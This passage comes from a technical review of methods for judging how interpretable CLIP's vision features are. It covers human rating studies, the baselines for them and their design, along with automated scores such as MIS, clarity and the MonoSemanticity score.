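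Two earlier studies have useful design details, although both compared methods with each other and not with random directions. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged features from two kinds of SAE in language models. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE or layer most of them came from. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), raters saw unlabelled sets of four generated images for 100 features of a vision model. They gave a score from 1 to 4 and wrote a short description of what the images shared. Asking for a description is a good idea because it lets researchers check whether different people saw the same theme.

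Some grids of shuffled images are also worth including. If raters find themes in 40% of those, their standard is too generous or the collection is too uniform for the test to be very informative. If random directions repeatedly produce the same few outlier images, raters will soon learn to recognise which grids come from random directions, so the researchers should check for repeated images before the rating starts.

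There seems to be no published study in which the same raters judged grids for both CLIP's features and random directions. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) had people interpret SAE features from CLIP and five other vision models, but they compared the models with each other. They also found that people can beat 50% on a two-way choice even when the example images carry almost no information, which is another reason to measure a baseline instead of assuming one.

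The closest existing comparison for CLIP is in an appendix by Korznikov and colleagues. They took trained SAEs for four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and made matching SAEs with entirely random weights. From each, they selected features active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and displayed ImageNet images from several levels of activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. A few raters could repeat the comparison blind, using the same grids, in about an afternoon.

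## Asking people to judge the features

Asking people whether a grid has a clear theme only records their impression, which may be wrong. Most large human studies of vision models have therefore used tasks with a correct answer. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. ("Unit" here covers both neurons and SAE features. In a convolutional network such as a ResNet, it usually means one channel, with its activation averaged over the image.)

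### Choosing between two images

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task that later studies built on. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended it to nine models. In their version, a trial goes as follows:

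1. The right side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit, and the left side shows nine that activate it least.
2. Two new images appear in the middle. One comes from near the top of the unit's ranking and the other from near the bottom.
3. The participant picks the new image that fits the right-hand set better and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows whether the choice was correct.

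Participants don't have to name the theme, or even know that the images have anything to do with a neural network. Guessing gives 50%.

Borowski and colleagues tested whether optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, help people understand units in GoogLeNet. People chose correctly 82% of the time with these images, but they were more accurate, faster and more confident with real ones. When people saw one example image instead of a set, accuracy with optimised images fell to 65%, again lower than with real images. The advantage of real images held for both experts and lay people. Zimmermann and colleagues later found the same advantage in all seven models for which they made optimised images. This is good evidence for using real images in a grid, though none of these tests included newer methods such as MACO.

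Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. Two of the models were versions of CLIP, one using a ResNet-50 and the other a vision transformer. With real images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, including both versions of CLIP. Larger models and larger training sets made no clear difference, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

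CLIP did stand out in how much easier its units were to interpret in later layers. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its score was 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet and 0.64 for the CLIP transformer, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The display may explain some of CLIP's trend, because participants saw whole images, and people often need to see the active patch to recognise an early feature in a vision transformer. But the ImageNet transformer had a weaker trend with the same display, so the display probably isn't the full explanation.

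The 80% accuracy comes from an easy version of the test, in which the new images were extreme. For each unit, the examples came from the top 180 of more than a million ImageNet training images, and the correct answers came from the next 20. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP's ResNet-50 and the ordinary ResNet-50 with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from the 99th percentile of activation, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. For the ordinary ResNet-50, they also tried a harder version with optimised images as examples, and accuracy was close to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

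The harder test would be unfair if strong and moderate activations came from two separate groups of images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 units in GoogLeNet and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. However, a theme can also change gradually, as in the CLIP neuron that responds strongly to Ghanaian flags and moderately to people of African descent. A high score on the easier test is therefore evidence that the unit is coherent, but little evidence that it is selective.

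### What people can do without the top images

A participant can also get the right answer by elimination, without working out what the unit responds to. If the least activating images show corn and so does one of the two new images, the other new image is probably correct. Colin and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, their 2026 study of six vision models. They took trials for two of Zimmermann's models and replaced the nine top images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images provide almost no information about the unit, so participants who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).

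In the original study, ResNet-50 had the higher score. Subtracting the baselines reverses the order:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the top images | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with middling images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The last row uses a different correction, which gives almost a tie. Suppose that people understand a fraction $u$ of the trials and always get those right, and that on the rest they do as well as they would with uninformative images. If $b$ is the baseline accuracy, then the overall accuracy is

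$$a = u + (1-u)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

This is the usual way to correct a test for guessing, and it seems more suitable here than subtraction because a model with a high baseline has less room to improve. The two baselines each have a margin of error of about 2 points, and the original scores have margins of their own, so chance could explain the 3.4-point difference in the third row. A 3-point lead in raw accuracy means very little when the baselines differ by 6 points, and the evidence doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret than ResNet-50.

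Colin and colleagues didn't run this control on a CLIP model, so there is no way to correct CLIP's score of about 80%.

### Pointing and describing

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. In both, participants saw nine images that strongly activate one SAE feature, a heatmap of each image showing where the feature is active, and an optimised image made with MACO. The heatmaps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and records how the feature's activation changes.

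In the first task, participants saw a new image and clicked where they thought the feature would be most active. The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all the points in the new image's heatmap. Let $p$ be the fraction of the heatmap with values no higher than the value at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same fraction for the heatmap's average value. The score is then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

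A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the highest point scores 1. Suppose a feature is active in one small spot, so that its average activation is higher than the activation in 80% of the image. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.875, and one at the 60th scores 0.375. If the activation is spread more evenly and the average falls at the 50th percentile, the same clicks score 0.95 and 0.60.

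Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but someone who clicked at random would average 0.50 on the evenly spread feature and only 0.35 on the concentrated one. Participants who have no idea what the feature is are also unlikely to click at random. They may well click on the main object, which could be a good strategy here because the experiment used features that were important to a classifier's prediction for a particular image, and many such features are probably active on the object the classifier is recognising. It would have been useful to ask some people to click after seeing examples of the wrong feature, but the study didn't do this.

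In the second task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions in two ways:

- **Plausibility** is how well a description matches the images. They cut a small square around the most active point of each of the nine top images, then used CLIP ViT-B/16 to calculate the average cosine similarity between the squares and the description. Descriptions compared with the images of other features averaged 0.19, and the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.
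- **Agreement** is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

They recruited about 440 native English speakers through the online platform Prolific, and 377 passed the quality checks. These participants gave about 13,400 usable answers. Two of the six models were supervised, meaning that they learned from labelled images. The others were CLIP, SigLIP and two versions of DINO, a model trained on images alone. All were the same size except for ViT-S, which is smaller. The table gives the median scores, with the pointing scores multiplied by 100, and the average confidence:

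| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four of the newer models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. CLIP came closest to it on plausibility, and SigLIP was near the bottom on most measures despite its similarity to CLIP. So training on captions doesn't seem to guarantee features that people can describe easily. CLIP's features were still meaningful to participants, with a median pointing score well above 50 and a plausibility score 0.076 above the baseline, compared with 0.083 for ViT-B.

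Confidence was a poor guide to which models people understood. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility. In Zimmermann's experiment, confident answers were more often correct for almost every model, at least with real images. Confidence may therefore help to tell which answers about one model are likely to be correct, but it can't replace a test when comparing models. DINOv2 would probably do well in any study that only asks people whether they can see a theme, despite its low scores.

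### How much depends on the method

The pointing scores assume that RISE correctly shows where a feature is active. Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. They also trained a second SAE on each model and looked separately at the features that reappeared in it, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. These are the pointing scores for four of the models:

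| Model | Original score | With HSIC heatmaps | Features found by both SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 |

ViT-B stayed in first place, but its lead over CLIP changed a great deal. With HSIC, the lead shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6, and CLIP overtook ViT-S. All the scores fell with HSIC, perhaps partly because the participants had learned about the features from RISE heatmaps. Among the features found by both SAEs, CLIP was only 2.1 points ahead of SigLIP, compared with 8.3 originally. Only half of CLIP's features reappeared in the second SAE, so its score depends more on the particular SAE than ViT-B's does. We can't tell from these results exactly how much harder CLIP's features are to understand than a supervised model's.

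The plausibility scores have a different weakness. A CLIP model judges whether the descriptions fit the images, including the descriptions of CLIP's own features. To check for bias, Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions again with six other vision-language models. With every scorer, ViT-B ranked above the four newer models and SigLIP ranked last. CLIP's rank varied more. It was first or tied for first among the newer models with most scorers, but it fell below both DINOs with BLIP, which also scores how well images and texts match. An accurate description could also get a low score from all of these scorers if the feature responds to something that vision-language models represent badly.

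The choice of features may have favoured the supervised models. Colin and colleagues selected 559 ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier on top of each model to recognise ImageNet classes. For each image, they chose the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, after excluding those active on more than 10% of patches. The supervised models had already learned to sort images into labelled classes, so their most important features for this task may be unusually close to things people have names for. CLIP learned to match images with captions, which cover much more than the main object. A selection based on captions might have included more features for places, styles or written text, but we don't know how those would have scored.

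All the features also came from the end of the image encoder, so the results don't cover CLIP's middle layers. None of the conditions used random directions, so we don't know how much of CLIP's 79.7 a direction without any special meaning would get.

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the scores. The strongest candidate was how concentrated a model's features are in small parts of the image, which had rank correlations of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a heatmap with one bright spot shows people where to look. But part of the correlation may come from the measurements, since the same RISE heatmaps determine how concentrated a feature is, where the correct clicks are, and which parts of the images count towards plausibility. Agreement scores don't use the heatmaps, though participants did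 see them before writing. Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea on individual units within each model. The contrast in a unit's activation map barely predicted how well people understood the unit, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14.

These scores did not correlate significantly with how well the models classified images, divided them into labelled regions, or grouped patches that belong to the same object. With only six models, however, a correlation must be very strong to be significant. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance at labelling regions was not significant ($p = 0.07$). The results therefore don't show that better models are just as easy to interpret.

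### Comparing SAE features with neurons

A simpler approach is to show people many grids and ask whether each one is interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did this with SAE features and neurons from every layer. The researchers randomly sampled 640 grids per layer, mixed the two kinds together, and rated each grid without knowing which kind it was. They counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Because researchers who work on SAEs might be biased, 16 students with no specialist knowledge did the same task, which took each about two hours.

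Both groups rated SAE features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers got lower ratings than those in early and late layers. The researchers give examples of middle-layer features that are hard to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects, or a vanishing point. A feature may therefore get a low rating because it is hard to see or name, even if it has a consistent meaning.

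The same researchers then labelled 6,600 features by hand, 200 from each layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. They sorted the features into eleven categories and checked each other's labels repeatedly. Nine categories were for recognisable patterns, such as lines, colours, textures, objects and fixed positions in the image. Of the other two, one was for features with several unrelated themes and one was for features with no theme. In all three models, early layers mostly had features for simple properties such as colour, and later layers had more features for objects and other high-level concepts.

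This is probably the broadest survey of what CLIP's features look like, and a useful guide to what to expect at each depth. But the labels describe only the top images and patches, and the researchers acknowledge that different people might categorise the same feature differently. Nobody used the labels to predict activations on new images. The blind ratings have the same limitation, but the comparison with neurons makes them more informative, because raters who were simply generous should have rated neurons highly too.

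A test with correct answers also favours learned directions over neurons, at least in convolutional networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three experiments with 481 participants, using the two-image choice. They started from 80 neurons in each network and found a matching direction for each one. To do this, they took the 300 images that most activated the neuron, used non-negative matrix factorisation to break the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

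In the second and third experiments, they tried to stop people from answering by elimination. If the top images showed monkeys, for instance, they looked for low-scoring images that also showed monkeys. When they couldn't find enough, they widened the search to broader categories, such as other mammals. The results were as follows:

| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
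| Original task | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions scored higher each time. For ResNet-50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the categories matched, so elimination can't explain the learned directions' advantage. The choice of directions also affected the comparison between networks. With neurons, ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly, but with learned directions ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead.

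However, each learned direction was fitted to 300 images that already had something in common, so clustering may have given it an advantage, as it may have for the k-means directions that Klindt and colleagues tested. A fairer test would fit directions in the same way to the top images of random directions. The researchers also looked through the matched trials by hand and concluded that matching had only partly solved the problem of elimination. They didn't test SAEs or CLIP.

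*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, where neurons were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Since AlexNet's neurons matched labelled concepts better than random directions did, neurons may fall between random directions and principal components. But this order is only a guess, because the two comparisons used different tests.

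### Designing a new study

A test of CLIP's features can usually rely on lay raters to compare one kind of direction with another, because experts and lay people reached the same conclusions in Borowski's experiment and in the blind ratings of SAE features. But the answers need quality checks. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and still had to discard 43% of the answers, some because people had taken part more than once. Their checks included obvious trials hidden among the real ones, limits on the time taken, and a rule against choosing the image in the same position more than 90% of the time.

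Mixing all the kinds of direction in one session helps with blinding and also means that each person applies the same standard to all of them. Zimmermann's participants each saw units from only one model, so differences between groups of people could look like differences between models. But mixing may also let raters learn from easy grids what to look for in hard ones. Showing the grids in a different random order to each person spreads that effect evenly.

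How to sample features depends on what the study is meant to show. A random sample from the dictionary supports conclusions about the whole dictionary. Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that wide layers wouldn't dominate the results. In 2026, Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for classification. This suits a study of what a classifier relies on, but it gave only 545 different features for CLIP, or 7% of its dictionary. If most of the others are rare and have no clear theme, as in the 2024 SAE with published statistics, the selected features will score much higher than the rest would.

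For a fixed number of answers, it is usually better to test more features than to ask more people about each one. Suppose a study tests $F$ features with $R$ answers each. The standard error of the average accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{FR}},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is how much the features' true accuracies differ from each other and $\sigma_r$ is how much single answers vary around a feature's true accuracy. More answers per feature reduce only the right-hand term. If the average accuracy is 75% and the features' accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, 1,200 answers can give quite different margins of error:

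| Features | Answers per feature | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | ±5.2 points |
| 400 | 3 | ±2.7 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | ±2.5 points |

If we ignore differences between raters, collecting three answers per feature reduces precision very little and lets us check whether people agree. At Zimmermann's pay rate of $2.79 for 40 trials, and with the same share of discarded answers, 1,200 usable answers would cost about $150 plus platform fees. A study that needs a verdict on each feature would need more answers per feature. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 per unit to keep the standard error for each unit to 10 points or less.

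In a pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2, Colin and colleagues also found that testing more units helped most. When they repeatedly drew 60 of the 80, the average had a standard deviation of only 0.006. A new study with 60 features would probably get a less precise average. The reported figures are consistent with drawing units without replacement, in which case any 60 of the 80 must have an average close to that of all 80. If the 60 came from a dictionary of thousands, the standard deviation would be about 0.013.

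The study also has to measure how well people do without understanding the feature, separately for each kind of direction. In a two-image task, some trials can replace the top images with middling ones. In a pointing task, some participants can see examples of a different feature before they click. For written descriptions, the study can score each description against another feature's images, as Colin and colleagues did for plausibility. Agreement also needs a baseline, because two people who both write "a dog" for every feature will agree perfectly. These baselines only show what people can do with uninformative examples, so random directions should go through the same trials.

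## Scoring features automatically

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units, but a single wide SAE for CLIP can have 49,152 features. To score that many, researchers replace the human viewer with a second model, an image encoder. They pass a feature's top images through the encoder and measure how close the resulting vectors are. If all the images show parrots, the vectors should be close together.

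### Scores based on the most extreme images

The interpretability index from Klindt and colleagues is the simplest score of this kind. It compares the top $M=5$ images for a direction $u$ with each other:

$$\mathrm{II}(u)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

Although they describe this as an average over pairs, the formula also includes each image paired with itself and divides by $M$ instead of the number of pairs. Neither difference affects the ranking of directions, because every direction has five images.

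The choice of similarity measure matters more. Klindt and colleagues mainly used LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in several layers of an image classifier. To compare LPIPS with human judgment, they had a program use it to do the two-image task from the 2023 study, choosing whichever new image was closer to one of the nine top images. The program's choices matched people's reasonably well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 (0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well in later layers. LPIPS is therefore a poor choice for CLIP's late layers. It would probably give a low score to OpenAI's spider neuron, whose top images include photos, drawings and written words.

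Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the same task with a better similarity measure. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses DreamSim, which combines several image encoders and was tuned to match human judgements of similarity. Let $E^+$ be the unit's top images, $E^-$ its least activating images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of image $q$ to the images in $E$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

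$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big),\qquad \Delta_{\pm}=s(q^{\pm},E^+)-s(q^{\pm},E^-),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but the code presumably divides by this value rather than multiplying by it, which matters for anyone reimplementing the score. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above 0.65, yet reported scores reach 0.99. With division, if $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the top images and 0.3 to the bottom ones, and $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.5, the difference is 0.5 and $p$ is about 0.96.

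The MIS predicts human accuracy very well, with a correlation of 0.98 for averages over models and 0.80 for single units. Noise in the human data would limit the single-unit correlation to about 0.82 even for a perfect score. To test predictions made in advance, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks, then recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

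Because they didn't have to pay participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models with better classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units, a trend that the nine models in the human study were too few to show. However, all 835 models had at least some training on ImageNet, so the trend may not apply to models trained only on captions.

The MIS also has the weaknesses of the human task. If a unit's top images have nothing in common, both new images might have a similarity of 0.2 to them. If the bottom images all show corn and $q^-$ does too, $q^-$ might have a similarity of 0.6 to the bottom images while $q^+$ has only 0.2. Then $p$ is 0.92. People used the same process of elimination to beat 50% without informative top images.

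*Clarity* avoids this problem by ignoring the bottom images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of a unit's top images, using vectors from a model such as Mobile-CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues found that about 30 images were enough for a stable average vector on ImageNet. Before comparing the images, they crop each one to the part that activates the unit, to reduce the influence of the background. Their cropping method doesn't yet work for vision transformers, so they approximate it with maps of where the unit is active. These maps can be misleading in CLIP's late layers, as the "Despair" feature showed.

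A unit can get the same clarity score whether its top images share one loose theme or fall into two tight ones. If 15 of a unit's top images show dogs and 15 show cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between groups, the clarity is 0.49. A unit whose 30 images all have a similarity of 0.49 to each other gets the same score. Dreyer and colleagues therefore add a polysemanticity score. They split the images into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. The unit for dogs and cars scores 0.75, and the other scores about 0.06.

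### The MonoSemanticity score

The score designed most directly for CLIP's SAE features is the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It covers the whole image collection instead of a fixed number of top images. For each feature, they rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate encoder, then

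$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m}.$$

This is an average similarity in which pairs count more if both images strongly activate the feature. Suppose a collection has only four images: a parrot in a tree, a parrot in a cage, a ruler and a phone. A feature's activations on them are 10, 8, 2 and 0, which become 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 after rescaling. With invented similarities, the calculation is as follows:

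| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree parrot and cage parrot | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.640 |
| Tree parrot and ruler | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Cage parrot and ruler | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Three pairs with the phone | 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.676 |

The score is $0.676/1.16$, or about 0.58. The ruler lowers it a little, and the phone has no effect.

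The formula above is from the version of the paper published at NeurIPS. An earlier version divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give 0.11 in this example. This also makes the score depend on how many irrelevant images the collection contains. With 96 more images that don't activate the feature, the score would fall from 0.11 to about 0.0001, while the NeurIPS formula would still give 0.58. In a collection of 50,000 images, a feature that responded at full strength to 50 identical images and to nothing else would score about 0.000001 under the earlier formula. Both versions of the paper report scores as high as 1.00, so the NeurIPS formula must have produced the results.

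Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on five layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 and used DINOv2 to measure similarity. These are the results for one type of SAE on CLIP's final output, where the dictionary size is a multiple of the layer's 768 dimensions:

| | Neurons | SAE, 1× | SAE, 4× | SAE, 16× | SAE, 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
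| Worst score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The best scores were similar in the other four layers. In every layer, the best neuron scored only 0.01 and the best feature in the largest dictionary scored 1.00. The paper emphasises these best scores, but the averages describe a typical feature better. As dictionary size increases, the average peaks and then falls, while the best score keeps rising, partly because a larger dictionary has more chances of an extreme score.

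### What raises the score

The best and worst neurons both score 0.01. Some of CLIP's neurons surely have more coherent top images than others, but MS doesn't measure the difference because almost every image has some weight in the score.

Suppose a neuron's activations on 50,000 images follow a normal distribution. After rescaling, the average activation is about 0.5, so an average pair of images has a weight of about 0.25. The 36 pairs among the top nine images have weights close to 1, but there are 1.25 billion pairs in total, so these 36 account for about one ten-millionth of the total weight. Even if the nine images were copies of the same photo, the score would stay close to the average similarity of all pairs of images in the collection, which is near zero for DINOv2.

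An SAE feature is inactive on most images, and those images get no weight in its score. The SAEs for CLIP's final output, at 64 times the layer's width, activate about 22 features per image, so an average feature is active on only about 23 of 50,000 images. Some features will be active on far fewer. A feature that fires on just two near-duplicates is coherent and gets a score close to 1, but it could be detecting a single popular photo. Such features may explain some of the perfect scores.

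The gap between neurons and SAE features may thus exist because the SAE found better directions or because it set the low activations to zero. The published scores don't separate these two causes. Giving each neuron a threshold, as suggested earlier for random directions, would make the comparison fairer.

The same problem affects random directions. None of these studies reports an MS for them, but a random direction also gives every image a score, so its MS should be close to a neuron's, which is about 0.01 when DINOv2 measures similarity and about 0.48 when CLIP ViT-B does. These values are easy to exceed, so exceeding them proves little.

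The threshold alone can make a large difference to the score. In the invented collection of 1,000 classes used earlier to explain random grids, a random direction's top nine might include five images from one class, two from another, and two from other classes. Suppose images from the same class have a similarity of 0.6 and other pairs have 0.01. If all 50,000 images count, the score is about 0.01. If only the top nine count, and count equally, 11 of the 36 pairs are from the same class and the score is 0.19, the same as the average for SAE features in the 4× column above. This isn't a fair estimate for real features, because most of them are active on more than nine images at that width.

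Sparsity also raises MS within SAEs. Pach and colleagues varied the number of features that the SAE could use per image, apparently with a dictionary of the same width as the layer. (Their caption gives 16 times the width, but the row for 20 features matches their other results for a 1× dictionary, not a 16× one.)

| Features per image | Average MS | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
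| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

Choosing an SAE by MS alone would favour the one that misses more than two thirds of the variation in CLIP's activations. Pach and colleagues recognise the trade-off and use 20 features per image. It isn't clear that people would find the sparsest features much easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues studied ordinary units and found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it.

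### Agreement with people

Pach and colleagues tested whether MS matches what people see in grids. They showed Mechanical Turk workers two grids, each with the top sixteen images for a different neuron or SAE feature, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of grids, from 71 participants in total, and used the majority answer.

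People agreed with MS in 82.8% of cases, on the assumption that all gaps between the two scores, up to 0.9, are equally common. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. (The main text of the earlier version gives lower figures of 79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5%, though the table in its appendix also reaches 100%.)

This is good evidence that a large difference in MS reflects a visible difference between grids, but most differences are much smaller. In the 4× dictionary above, the features' scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, so two random features typically differ by about 0.2. People agreed with the score only 66% to 71% of the time when the gap was 0.1 to 0.3. MS is therefore useful for sorting a large dictionary into rough groups, but a difference of 0.1 between two features means very little.

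The question is also about coherence, which is close to what MS measures. Unlike participants in the study behind the MIS, these participants didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to a new image. The agreement therefore supports MS as a measure of how similar the top images look, but not as a measure of selectivity.

### Steering LLaVA with scored features

Pach and colleagues also tested whether SAE features affect the output of LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder. They inserted an SAE after layer 22 of the encoder, set one feature to a chosen value at every image patch, and passed the decoded result to the language model. In one example, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem first mentioned attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils.

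To measure the effect, they steered 100 features and compared the results with difference-in-means, a method that gets a direction by subtracting one average activation vector from another. GPT-4.1-mini judged the output:

| | SAE features | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Added concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Unwanted concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
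| Unrelated content stayed | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features were no better at adding or removing a concept, but they did much less damage to the rest of the answer. This is some evidence that their effects are selective. The comparison doesn't validate MS, because it is between two kinds of direction, not between features with high and low scores. Pach and colleagues report that high-scoring features don't always have precise effects. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. Some features had no clear effect.

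### The choice of comparison model

A score based on image similarity depends on which model measures the similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between images from Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 with DINOv3. CLIP's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated images seem fairly alike. MS followed the same order, highest with CLIP as the comparison model and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the features came from.

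Much of this difference disappears if we subtract the baseline. Let $b$ be the average similarity of all pairs of images. A corrected score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MS}-b}{1-b},$$

which is 0 for a feature no more coherent than the whole collection and 1 for a perfect one. For the SAE with the 4× dictionary on CLIP's final output, the average MS is 0.19 with DINOv2 and 0.61 with CLIP ViT-B. The plain neurons' averages of 0.01 and 0.48 are good estimates of the two baselines, and the corrected scores are 0.18 and 0.25. A paper that reports MS or clarity should always give the baseline, because 0.61 could be a good score or a poor one.

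Filus and Pokuciński propose a different solution, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no comparison model. It represents each image as the set of SAE features active on it. A feature counts as active if its activation exceeds its average on the training images. The similarity of two images is the number of features they share divided by the number active on either. If one image activates features for dogs, fur and grass, and another activates features for dogs, fur and sofas, they share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. A feature's TMS is the average similarity of up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

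TMS ranks DINOv3 features in mostly the same order as MS, with rank correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90.

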